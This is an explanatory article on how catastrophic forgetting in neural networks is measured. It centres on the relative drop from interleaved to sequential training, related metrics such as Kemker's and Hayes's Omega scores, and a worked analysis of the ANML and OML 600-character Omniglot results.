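# Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting by the Drop from Interleaved to Sequential Training

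## Why is forgetting measured against interleaved training?

Catastrophic forgetting, called catastrophic interference in older papers, is the tendency of artificial neural networks to lose what they have learned, quickly and almost completely, when they are trained on new material. A network that recognises cats and is then trained only on dogs may end up labelling every cat a dog. This is a practical problem because new data keep arriving after training ends. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that updating a network on the new data alone does not work, so companies tend to retrain from scratch on all the data, at great cost. Researchers in continual learning look for cheaper ways to update networks.

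To measure forgetting, researchers need something to compare the network trained in sequence with. One common choice is a copy of the same network trained on all the material shuffled together. The relative drop is the gap between the two networks' accuracies, divided by the shuffled copy's accuracy. *Learning to Continually Learn* (2020) reported it for five methods on 600 image classes. Researchers also test the network on the old material before and after the new training to see how far its score falls. This looks more direct, but the result can be misleading because of how networks train.

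### Shared weights

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training feeds it an example, computes the error of the output as a single number (the loss, which is zero when the output is exactly right), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight $w$ and a small step size $\eta$, the learning rate, the update is

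$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

The derivatives for all the weights together make up the gradient. The network uses the same weights for every input, so a change that improves the output for one example also alters the output for others.

A task is a block of training data with its own test set, and it can be as small as a single image class. In sequential training, the network trains on task 1, then task 2, and so on, without returning to earlier data unless the method stores some. In interleaved training, also called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) training, the network trains on examples drawn at random from the pooled data of all tasks. Both use the same update rule and differ only in the order of the examples.

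*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains that under interleaving, each example moves the weights only a little. Some of these movements cancel and others add up, and over time the weights settle at values that suit the whole collection. In a sequential run, the gradient contains no term for task 1 while the network trains on task 2, so nothing stops the weights from moving away from the values that suited task 1. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage would be mild, since the many small updates for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

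### The addition-facts experiment

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that forgetting could be severe. They taught arithmetic to a small network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. The input encoded two digits and an operation, and the output encoded the answer. They first trained the network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within five passes through the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After ten passes it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of the ones right. Early on, performance dropped even on 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets.

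The same network learned every pair of digits, for both addition and multiplication, when training drew at random from the full set, according to *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) and *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (Murre, 1992). So 50 hidden units were enough to learn the ones and the twos together, and lack of capacity cannot explain the collapse. Hetherington and Seidenberg also found much the same forgetting with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units, and when Murre trained small networks to reproduce random patterns, going from 5 hidden units to 20 seemed to make recall slightly worse.

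Changing the order of training, on the other hand, made a large difference to forgetting. In one simulation, Hetherington and Seidenberg gradually faded old sums out while fading new sums in. Thirty-five passes after the network was last trained on the ones sums, it still got 11.8 of 13 right on average. Murre found that mixing three or four randomly chosen old patterns into the training on each new one strongly reduced forgetting, whereas learning ten patterns one at a time left the network worse at reproducing them than it was before any training.

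These results are the main argument for using interleaved training as the reference. It keeps the network and the data the same but changes the training order, which is the suspected cause of forgetting.

A network whose accuracy has collapsed may still retain much of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg took a network that had fallen to 12.5% accuracy on the ones and trained it on them again, mixed with sums it had never seen. Its accuracy on the ones reached 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five, and it relearned them faster than it learned the new sums. Much of the old knowledge was evidently still in the weights, but a plain accuracy test could not detect it. Every measure based on accuracy tests has the same limit.

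### The accuracy table

The before-and-after test has a standard bookkeeping. Train on $T$ tasks in sequence, and after each one test the network on all of them. Write $a(i,j)$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. The results fill a square table with one row per moment in training and one column per task. The diagonal entry $a(j,j)$ is the score on a task just after the network learned it, and the bottom row holds the scores at the end. The retention forgetting of task $j$ is

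$$f_j = a(j,j) - a(T,j),$$

which one usually averages over the first $T-1$ tasks, since the last has had no time to fade. For McCloskey and Cohen's network, with the ones as task 1 and the twos as task 2, $a(1,1)$ is 100% and $a(2,1)$ is 0%, so retention forgetting is 100 percentage points.

Retention forgetting is quick to compute and needs no second network. But it measures the fall from $a(j,j)$, the network's score on task $j$ after training on only tasks 1 to $j$. There may be no single set of weights that reaches these scores on every task at once, in which case some of the fall would happen whatever the training order.

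### Conflict and order

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, use driving to illustrate the difference between interference and forgetting. Learning to drive on the right may be hard while also learning to drive on the left, because the two skills conflict. Someone who learns to drive and then doesn't drive for years may instead forget how. Either problem can lower a score.

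A network with one weight $w$, whose output is $w$ times its input, shows the difference exactly. In task A the input is 1 and the target is 1. In task B the input is also 1, but the target is 0. With squared error, the loss on A is $(w-1)^2$ and the loss on B is $w^2$.

| Training | Final $w$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
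| A and B interleaved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Judged by the before-and-after test, the sequential run is a catastrophe: the loss on A goes from 0 to 1. But look at what any weight could have achieved. The mean loss over the two tasks is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first term comes from the conflict between the tasks. It is 0.25 for every $w$, so no training schedule can avoid it. The second term comes from the order of training, and is zero for the interleaved network and 0.25 for the sequential one. So half of the sequential network's final loss of 0.5 is not due to forgetting in the usual sense.

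When a network alternates between A and B, their updates nearly cancel. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ ends up swinging between 0.56 and 0.44, and with a rate of 0.01, between 0.505 and 0.495. In the sequential run, at a rate of 0.1, each step on B multiplies $w$ by 0.8. Starting from 1, $w$ reaches 0.51 after three steps, which is almost exactly the best compromise, then falls to 0.11 after ten. The harm from training sequentially therefore depends on how long the network trains on B.

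The result is similar in a physical system. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (Ibrahim, 2026) simulates networks of resistors in which the adjustable weights are conductances, the inputs are two fixed voltages and the output is the voltage at a third point. Task A asked for an output of 1 on inputs (1, 0) and 0 on inputs (0, 1), and task B asked for the reverse. In one representative run, the loss on A rose from 0.081 to 0.494 during training on B, a forgetting score of 0.412. Ibrahim trained no network on both tasks together, but we can calculate a lower limit on the loss such a network could have reached. Holding both inputs at 1 puts every point in the network at 1, and voltages add, so the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must sum to 1. The two losses are then the same $(w-1)^2$ and $w^2$ as before, with $w$ now the output for (1, 0), and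 their mean cannot go below 0.25. The sequential network's loss on B was 0.088, so its mean loss was 0.291, only 0.04 above that limit, even though the forgetting score looks severe.

More training on B widens the gap, as expected from the one-weight case. In Ibrahim's 40-node networks, average forgetting rose from 0.205 with 300 steps per task to 0.779 with 3,000.

Training order can do harm even when the tasks don't contradict each other. Consider a model with two weights and output $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Task A maps the input (1, 1) to 1, and task B maps (1, 0) to 0. The weights (0, 1) solve both perfectly, and interleaved training finds them. Sequential training from zero reaches (0.5, 0.5) after task A. Task B then moves only the first weight, because its second input is 0, and training ends at (0, 0.5). The output on A is now 0.5 instead of 1, for a loss of 0.25, all of it due to the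 training order. The addition facts are a similar case, since mixed training learned them all.

Most real tasks lie between these toy cases. In one experiment in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), the last task in a sequence shares fewer and fewer classes with the first, and forgetting grows as the overlap shrinks. The classes differ but don't contradict each other, so this looks closer to the two-weight example than to driving on both sides of the road. In another experiment in the paper, moving two similar tasks further apart in the sequence also increased forgetting.

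Interleaved training does not always give the better result. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) compares mixed training with training in blocks. Blocking lowers performance on the skill trained first, as expected, but when the skills require different answers to the same inputs, blocking improves a different measure. When skills conflict enough, the interleaved network's performance is therefore no longer a reliable estimate of the best achievable result.

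### Separate, simultaneous, sequential

Rolnick and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of conflict between tasks from the effect of training order. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network controls an agent and learns from the rewards the agent collects, on three tasks from DMLab, a set of simulated 3-D environments. They trained a separate network on each task, one network on all three tasks simultaneously, and one network on the tasks in a repeating sequence. The total amount of experience on each task was the same in all three setups.

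Comparing separate with simultaneous training exposes conflict, because the only change is that the tasks now share weights. Comparing simultaneous with sequential training exposes the effect of order. (The paper's word for conflict is "interference", and it covers mutual help as well as harm. This is a narrower use than in the 1989 work, where interference meant forgetting itself.)

| Task | Separate | Simultaneous | Sequential | Sequential with CLEAR |
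|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 29.24 | 32.35 | 17.99 | 31.40 |
| Collecting | 8.79 | 8.81 | 5.01 | 8.00 |
| Keys | 19.91 | 20.56 | 10.87 | 18.13 |

Sharing a network did not hurt performance here. Simultaneous training matched separate training on the collecting task and beat it by about 11% on the exploring task, perhaps because all three tasks need the same basic skills of seeing and moving about. Sequential training scored 43% to 47% below simultaneous training, so essentially all of the shortfall on these three tasks comes from the order of training.

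The percentages are based on reward averaged over all of training, including the periods when the sequential network was training on another task, and every task recurred. They therefore don't measure the relative drop on a test at the end of a sequence, but they do clearly show the direction and rough size of the effect.

The last column shows CLEAR, the method the paper introduced. Half of its training data is new experience and half is replay, or stored earlier experience. It also penalizes the network when its behaviour on the stored experience drifts from what it was when that experience was collected. CLEAR came within 3% of simultaneous training on the exploring task and within 12% on the keys task, without training on new experience from all three tasks at once.

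Rolnick and colleagues treat both the separate and the simultaneous scores as upper bounds for a sequential learner. The choice between them hardly matters when tasks conflict as little as these do, but it matters a lot when there is more conflict. In the one-weight example, two separate networks would reach zero loss on both tasks, so measuring against them would count the sequential network's entire loss of 0.5 as forgetting. Measuring against the interleaved network counts only 0.25.

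## How is the relative drop calculated?

The relative drop takes two training runs, one test and a division. Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, measured it on 600 classes of handwritten characters, with 15 training images and 5 test images per class. The general procedure is:

1. Choose the starting weights, the training data for all $T$ tasks, and an order for the tasks.
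2. Train one copy of the network on the tasks in that order.
3. Take another copy with the same starting weights and train it on the same data in shuffled order. This copy is the oracle.
4. Test both copies on held-out examples from all $T$ tasks.
5. Subtract the sequential copy's accuracy from the oracle's, and divide by the oracle's.

In symbols, the relative drop is

$$D = \frac{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{seq}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{seq}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

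Beaulieu and colleagues trained each copy on every image exactly once, one image per update, so both runs had 9,000 updates. By the end, the sequential copy had not trained on the first character for 8,985 updates. Their method, ANML, uses one network to switch parts of another on and off. It scored 71% after interleaved training and 63.8% after sequential training, a relative drop of 7.2/71, or about 10%.

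$A_{\text{seq}}$ is the average of the bottom row of the accuracy table, so nobody has to test the network during the run. But $D$ can be the same for a network that lost a little accuracy on every task and for one that lost a few tasks entirely.

Some papers use a similar-looking formula that leaves out the oracle. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines forgetting as one minus the ratio of a task's current score to the same network's score just after learning that task. Suppose a network averages 90% on tasks it has just learned and 60% on them at the end, while the oracle gets 75%. This definition gives 33% forgetting, and the relative drop is 20%.

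### What the values mean

A relative drop of 0 means the sequential copy did as well as the oracle. A drop of 1 would require a sequential accuracy of 0, which guessing usually prevents. The drop is negative when the sequential copy does better than the oracle, either through luck or because the order of the tasks helped.

The relative drop and the absolute gap can rank methods differently:

| Method | Oracle | Sequential | Absolute gap | Relative drop |
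|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 25% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 50% |
| C | 40% | 36% | 4 points | 10% |

A and B both lose 20 points, but B loses half of its interleaved accuracy and A only a quarter. The argument for dividing is that 20 points is a much bigger loss for a network that could only have reached 40%. C has the smallest loss on either measure, but anyone who wanted a working classifier would still pick A, which ends at 60%. The two accuracies are therefore worth reporting alongside the drop, since readers can calculate both measures from them.

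For a loss, where lower is better, the sign flips:

$$D_{\text{loss}} = \frac{L_{\text{seq}} - L_{\text{oracle}}}{L_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

Zero still means no difference, and a negative value means that the sequential copy did better. But a value of 1 now means that the sequential loss is twice the interleaved loss, and there is no upper limit. In the one-weight example with conflicting tasks, the sequential loss was 0.5 and the interleaved loss was 0.25, so $D_{\text{loss}}$ is 1. In the two-weight example, the interleaved loss was zero, so the ratio is undefined even though the damage was modest.

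The relative drop also depends on the kind of score, so two drops are comparable only if they use the same kind. Suppose a language model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2, an increase of 10%. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. The same change raises perplexity from 7.4 to 9.0, an increase of 22%. Accuracy and error rate also give different results. If the oracle gets 99% right and the sequential copy 98%, accuracy drops by 1%, but the error rate doubles.

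### The floor set by guessing

A plain network that learns one class at a time usually ends up naming the last class for every input. If the test set has the same number of images for each of $n$ classes, this gets $1/n$ of them right, the same as guessing at random. (A network can do worse than that, but it takes some systematic error.) So the largest drop one would normally see is

$$D_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1}{n \, A_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

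With two classes and an oracle accuracy of 95%, a network that has forgotten everything still scores 50% by chance, so the relative drop is 45/95, or about 47%. A reader who doesn't know the number of classes might think that half of the knowledge had survived.

| Classes | Chance accuracy | Largest drop, oracle at 95% | Largest drop, oracle at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 47% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 83% |
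| 100 | 1% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 600 | 0.17% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

When each task contains several classes, the floor depends on the number of tasks instead. *Memory-Efficient Semi-Supervised Continual Learning* (Smith, Balloch and colleagues, 2021) split the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. A plain network ended at 15.6%, 8.2% and 4.3% respectively, below the 20%, 10% and 5% that perfect recall of the last task alone would have given. Against the paper's oracle, which reached 56.7%, the relative drops are 72%, 86% and 92%. The drop rose mainly because one task was a smaller share of the test.

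To remove the floor, subtract chance accuracy $c$ from both scores before dividing:

$$D_c = \frac{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{seq}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - c}.$$

In the two-class case, falling to 50% accuracy now counts as a drop of 100%, and falling to 72.5%, halfway to chance, counts as 50% instead of 24%. With 600 classes the correction makes almost no difference, and ANML's drop stays at about 10%. So the correction matters mainly when there are few classes or the oracle is weak.

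Guessing distorts retention forgetting more. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that guesses at random on five tasks of two classes each. It scores 50% on the first task when there are only two classes, and 10% on that task at the end, when there are ten. The usual formula counts this as 40 percentage points of forgetting, though the classifier never learned anything. The relative drop doesn't have this problem because the oracle also faces all ten classes, so a guessing oracle would score 10% too and the drop would be zero.

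Michel and colleagues correct for this by dividing a model's scores by those of the random classifier. This helps when comparing different moments in one run, but it would not change the relative drop, because dividing $A_{\text{oracle}}$ and $A_{\text{seq}}$ by the same chance level leaves their ratio unchanged. $D_c$ therefore subtracts the chance level instead.

### Seeds, task orders and small denominators

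Each pair of runs gives a different value of $D$, because the starting weights and the order of the tasks vary with the random seed. The task order affects only the sequential copy, since the oracle trains on data from all the tasks shuffled together.

Final accuracy can depend heavily on the order in which classes are learned. Six CIFAR-100 classes can be arranged into a sequence of three two-class tasks in 90 ways, and Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, ran a continual learning method on all of them. Final accuracy differed by as much as 20% between the easiest and hardest sequences. Sequences tended to be harder when neighbouring tasks had little in common.

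Researchers usually try three to five random orders. In an example from Lai and colleagues, three orders overstated the average accuracy and greatly understated the spread. The error in the average was due to chance, because random orders give an unbiased estimate of it, however many possible orders there are. Underestimating the spread is a real weakness of the practice, because three draws rarely include the extremes. The usual formula also divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two, which on average gives two-thirds of the true variance.

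For years, many papers on class-incremental learning used only one class order, the one that random seed 1993 produces. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) used this order in its main comparison, then repeated the experiment with five other seeds. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but that doesn't make the drop from one order a good estimate of the average drop.

Beaulieu and colleagues did many more runs than most, training ten models for each method and running each model on ten sequences of randomly chosen and ordered characters. Their comparison of ANML with its oracle gave a p-value of $1.27 \times 10^{-34}$, which is about what a one-sided rank test gives when all 100 runs on one side beat all 100 on the other. But ten runs that start from the same model are not independent. Comparing only the ten model averages on each side would give a p-value of at least 1 in 184,756, or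 about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The gap is still clear, but the published p-value greatly overstates the certainty that ten models can support.

*What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026), which measures forgetting in networks that outline structures in gynecological scans, reports standard deviations across test cases, not training seeds. They show how much the score varies from one patient to the next, but not how much it would change if someone trained the network again.

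With several runs, there are two ways to average. Suppose that one run has an oracle at 80% and a sequential copy at 60%, and another has 20% and 5%. The individual drops are 25% and 75%, and their mean is 50%. If we average the accuracies first, the oracle has 50% and the sequential copy 32.5%, and the drop is 35%. The two are related by

$$D_{\text{ratio of means}} = \frac{\sum_i A_{\text{oracle},i} \, D_i}{\sum_i A_{\text{oracle},i}},$$

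so the ratio of means is also an average of the individual drops, but it gives more weight to runs with a strong oracle. The mean of ratios gives every run the same weight, including those where the oracle barely learned anything. I.e., one bad oracle run can dominate it.

Small denominators cause trouble even without averaging. If the errors in the two accuracies are independent, with standard errors $s_{\text{seq}}$ and $s_{\text{oracle}}$, the standard error of $D$ is approximately

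$$\frac{A_{\text{seq}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}} \sqrt{\left(\frac{s_{\text{seq}}}{A_{\text{seq}}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_{\text{oracle}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}}\right)^2}.$$

If an oracle scores 80% and a sequential copy scores 60%, each with a standard error of 2 points, the relative drop is 25% with a standard error of 3 points. If the scores are 8% and 6% with the same standard errors, the relative drop is still 25%, but its standard error is 31 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no drop to a large one. The absolute gap has a standard error of 2.8 points in both cases.

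A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for $D$ without the approximation. It draws the trained models at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each model together, recomputes $D$ from the averages, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting values is the 95% confidence interval. If the sequential copy and the oracle share their starting weights, each draw should pick them as a pair.

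### The older ratios of Kemker and colleagues

Dividing by the score of a network trained on everything at once was not new in 2020. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, had proposed three scores, all averaged over the course of training. They call a task a "session" and the first one the "base set". With $T$ sessions, the scores are

$$\Omega_{\text{base}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{\alpha_{\text{base},i}}{\alpha_{\text{ideal}}}, \qquad
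\Omega_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \alpha_{\text{new},i}, \qquad
\Omega_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{\alpha_{\text{all},i}}{\alpha_{\text{ideal}}}.$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{base},i}$ is the accuracy on the base set after session $i$, $\alpha_{\text{new},i}$ is the accuracy on session $i$ right after learning it, and $\alpha_{\text{all},i}$ is the accuracy on everything up to that point. The denominator $\alpha_{\text{ideal}}$ is the base-set accuracy of a plain network trained offline, with all the data available. $\Omega_{\text{base}}$ measures retention, $\Omega_{\text{new}}$ measures the ability to learn, and $\Omega_{\text{all}}$ measures both. Higher is better for all three.

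They ran three benchmarks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200) and sound clips (AudioSet):

- **Data permutation:** every session contains the same data, but with the input features scrambled in a new way.
- **Incremental class learning:** the base set contains half of the classes, and each later session adds one class.
- **Multi-modal learning:** the network learns birds and then sounds, or the reverse.

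The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 400 units for the plain one, and the results are now of historical interest. But they are useful for seeing how the scores work. These are the results for learning bird species one at a time:

| Method | $\Omega_{\text{base}}$ | $\Omega_{\text{new}}$ | $\Omega_{\text{all}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.031 |
| EWC (protects weights that mattered earlier) | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
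| FEL (sparse connections) | 0.316 | 1.000 | 0.361 |
| GeppNet (stores and replays all data) | 0.628 | 0.640 | 0.585 |
| GeppNet+STM (replays in a "sleep" phase) | 0.727 | 0.232 | 0.626 |

The plain network scores perfectly on learning new species but close to zero on overall performance. Each session contains a single species, so a network that always answers with that species gets 100% on it. EWC, by contrast, retained a little of the base set and learned none of the new species.

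A network that always names the newest species would score 1/101 after the first addition and 1/200 after the last, or 0.7% on average. Dividing that by the 62.1% the plain network got on the birds when trained offline gives an $\Omega_{\text{all}}$ of about 0.011, so the plain network's 0.031 is slightly better than always naming the newest species. On the ten digits, the same calculation gives a floor of about 0.13, and EWC scored 0.133. The plain network scored 0.181 there, about six times its score on birds, but most of the difference comes from the higher floor.

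The fixed denominator is a bigger problem. In incremental class learning, $\Omega_{\text{all}}$ divides the accuracy on up to 200 species by the offline accuracy on the first 100, and telling 200 species apart is harder than telling 100 apart. Suppose an offline network gets 80% on 100 species and 60% on 200. A continual learner that matched it would score 60/80, or 0.75, at the last session. One minus the ratio would then give a 25% drop, even though sequential training had not reduced accuracy.

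The multi-modal experiment has only two sessions. The plain network's accuracy on birds fell from 61.8% to 20.3% after it learned the sounds. Dividing 20.3% by the offline accuracy on birds, 62.1%, gives the published $\Omega_{\text{base}}$ of 0.327. The published $\Omega_{\text{all}}$ of 0.610 is the average of this ratio and the equivalent ratio for sounds, 41.2/46.1 = 0.894. So Kemker and colleagues evidently used a separate denominator for each dataset in this benchmark.

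### Dividing by an offline model at each step

Kanan, one of the paper's co-authors, and two colleagues soon changed the denominator. Hayes, Cahill and Kanan (2018), in *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning*, studied networks that learn from one example at a time in a single pass, and scored them with

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{\text{offline},t}},$$

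where $\alpha_{\text{offline},t}$ is the accuracy of an offline network at the same test. The reference now changes along with the problem, and a learner that always matches it scores exactly 1.

Scores above 1 are possible. On CORe50, a dataset of short videos of household objects, a network that stored and replayed every example scored 1.033 with the videos in their natural order, so its average drop was −3.3%.

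In the same experiments, one large gap had nothing to do with forgetting. A network with no stored examples scored 0.034 on the birds whether they arrived species by species or shuffled. That is 97% lower than the offline network's score, but none of the difference came from the order of the classes. One pass, one example at a time, was not enough to learn 200 species. On CORe50 the order did matter, with scores of 0.808 for the shuffled stream and 0.324 class by class. The choice of a fair reference therefore makes a big difference to the result.

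Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019) used the same per-step score in *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* to evaluate a method that replays compressed versions of the network's intermediate outputs for earlier images. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, REMIND scored 0.855 and plain fine-tuning scored 0.288. On questions about computer-generated images, REMIND scored 0.979 when the questions were grouped by type and 0.720 when they were shuffled, perhaps because the grouping worked like a curriculum.

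The REMIND paper gives average accuracies as well, which shows how much averaging ratios can matter. For fine-tuning on CORe50, class by class, $\Omega$ is 0.334. But the average accuracy was 11.95% against 56.99% for the offline network, a ratio of 0.21. The reason is that every test covered all ten classes, including those the network had not met yet, so even the offline network scored low early on. The following made-up accuracies reproduce the published averages:

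| Classes learned | Offline | Fine-tuned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 57% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 8 | 75% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 93% | 10% | 0.11 |
| **Mean** | **57%** | **12%** | **0.33** |

The first test comes before the network has anything to forget, so its ratio is 1, which is more than half of the total. At the end of the sequence the relative drop is 1 − 10/93, or 89%, but one minus $\Omega$ is only 67%. On ImageNet, where the tests covered only the classes learned so far and the offline network did well throughout, the two ways of averaging nearly agree. For REMIND, 78.68/91.95 is 0.856 and $\Omega$ is 0.855.

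Later work on streaming continued to use the per-step score. In *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, Khawand, Hanappe and Colliaux (2023) reported a score of 0.801 on ImageNet for a method that trains only the classifier on top of a frozen network, compared with 0.752 for its predecessor. They note that scores above 1 are rare in practice.

To convert between the two measures, write $D_t$ for the relative drop at test $t$. Then

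$$1 - \Omega = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{\text{offline},t}}\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t.$$

One minus the per-step $\Omega$ is the average of the relative drops at each test. It equals the final relative drop if the only test is at the end, or if the earlier drops average the same as the final one. In both cases, the offline network must also be the oracle used to calculate the relative drop. With Kemker's fixed denominator, even one minus the last term is not a relative drop unless the offline network does equally well on the base set and on all the data together.

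In practice the drop usually grows during training, so one minus $\Omega$ underestimates the final drop. Smith and colleagues report both numbers, using a version of $\Omega$ that also weights tasks by their number of classes. For the plain network on ten tasks, one minus $\Omega$ is 65% and the final drop is 86%. For their own method, DistillMatch, the numbers are 23% and 34%.

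## What did the 600-class experiment find?

Beaulieu and colleagues trained five methods to recognise 600 handwritten characters, one character after another. Ordinary networks lost about 99% of the accuracy they reached with interleaved training, while ANML lost about 10%. The researchers concluded that ANML had solved most of the forgetting problem in this test, and they credited its gating network, which switches parts of the main network on and off. Three of them later helped to show that ANML does just as well without the gating network.

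### The characters and the test

The images came from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 handwritten examples of each character. The researchers used 963 characters to prepare the networks and held out the other 660 for the test. The split is by alphabet, with 30 in the first group and 20 in the second, according to *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023).

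Each run used 600 of the 660 held-out characters, chosen at random and presented in random order. After a single pass through the training images, the network had to choose among all 600 characters for each test image, without being told which part of the sequence the image came from.

The 600-class sequence was three times as long as the previous record. Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, had reached 200 characters with a method called OML (online-aware meta-learning). An earlier gating method had reached 500 tasks, but it received the identity of the current task as an input.

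### Practising for the test

OML and ANML prepare for the test by meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights so that it learns well in later training, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the network gives good answers now.

The ideal practice round would be a full rehearsal: learn 600 characters in a row, measure the final error, and calculate which starting weights would have made it smaller. But this calculation has to run backwards through all 9,000 updates, which takes too much memory and gives unstable gradients. Javed and White's solution was a much shorter rehearsal. In the version that Beaulieu and colleagues used, each round goes as follows:

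1. Copy the network, pick one of the 963 characters, and replace the copy's weights leading to that character's output with random ones.
2. Train the copy on the character's 20 images, one at a time.
3. Measure the copy's error on those 20 images and on 64 more, drawn at random from all 963 characters.
4. Work backwards through the 20 updates to find how the original network's weights should have differed to lower this error. Nudge them in that direction and discard the copy.

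The 64 extra images penalise forgetting, because a copy that learns the new character by overwriting the others does badly on them. The researchers ran 20,000 rounds. The first step used random weights so that the copy would not already know the character it was about to learn.

### Five methods and their frozen layers

| Method | Preparation on the 963 characters | Layers that learn the 600 characters |
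|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | None | All |
| Pretraining and transferring | Ordinary interleaved training | Last two |
| OML | Meta-learning | Last two |
| OML, one layer | Meta-learning | Last one |
| ANML | Meta-learning, with a gating network | Last one of the main network |

All five networks had about 6 million weights. About 3 million of these could change during the test in OML, 1 million in one-layer OML and 2 million in ANML. To make the comparison fair, pretraining used 1.68 million images, the same number as the meta-learning rounds.

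In the three meta-learned methods, the layers that turn an image into features stayed frozen throughout the 600 characters, so the experiment only tested forgetting in the last one or two layers. When Beaulieu and colleagues let ANML's whole main network learn, its accuracy at 600 characters fell from 63.8% to 31.5%, and to 24.7% when the last layer of the gating network could learn too. OML's accuracy fell below 1% once its last convolutional layer could learn.

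### How the gate limits the damage

ANML's main network turns an image into features $h_k$. Its gating network looks at the same image and produces a number $g_k$ between 0 and 1 for each feature. The last layer then scores each character $c$ by

$$o_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, g_k h_k .$$

With the standard loss for classification, one training image changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_{ck} = -\eta\,(p_c - y_c)\, g_k h_k,$$

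where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to character $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the right character and 0 for all others. For every character learned earlier, $y_c$ is 0, so each image of a new character weakens the old characters' links to whatever features the image activates. This is how a last layer forgets. If the gate shuts feature $k$, then $g_k$ is 0 and none of its links change. The damage is limited to features that old and new characters share.

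On average, the gate cut the share of active features from 52.8% to 5.9%. If images activated features independently, an image would share about 6% of its active features with another image instead of 53%. But sparse features alone are not enough to prevent forgetting, as OML's were even sparser, at 3.9%, and it forgot far more than the gated model.

### The results at 600 characters

Beaulieu and colleagues give a numerical oracle accuracy only for ANML. The OML oracle accuracies can be calculated by dividing the sequential accuracy by one minus the relative drop, which gives 18.2/0.2968 = 61.3% for OML and 44.2/0.728 = 60.7% for one-layer OML.

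| Method | Sequential | Oracle | Absolute gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANML | 63.8% | 71% | 7.2 points | 10% |
| OML, one layer | 44.2% | about 61% (back-calculated) | about 17 points | 27.2% |
| OML | 18.2% | about 61% (back-calculated) | about 43 points | 70.32% |
| Pretraining and transferring | under 1% | not stated | not stated | 99% |
| Training from scratch | under 1% | not stated | not stated | 99% |

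The back-calculated figures fit the paper's claim that ANML trained in sequence beat the oracles of all the other methods.

The two OML rows show most clearly that the relative drop can reveal a difference that would not show up in interleaved training alone. With the same preparation, oracle accuracy is almost the same whether one layer or two can learn, but sequential accuracy is 26 points higher when only one can.

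ANML beats one-layer OML by 20 points when the characters are learned in sequence and by 10 points when they are shuffled. So about half of its lead comes from learning better in general, regardless of the order of training.

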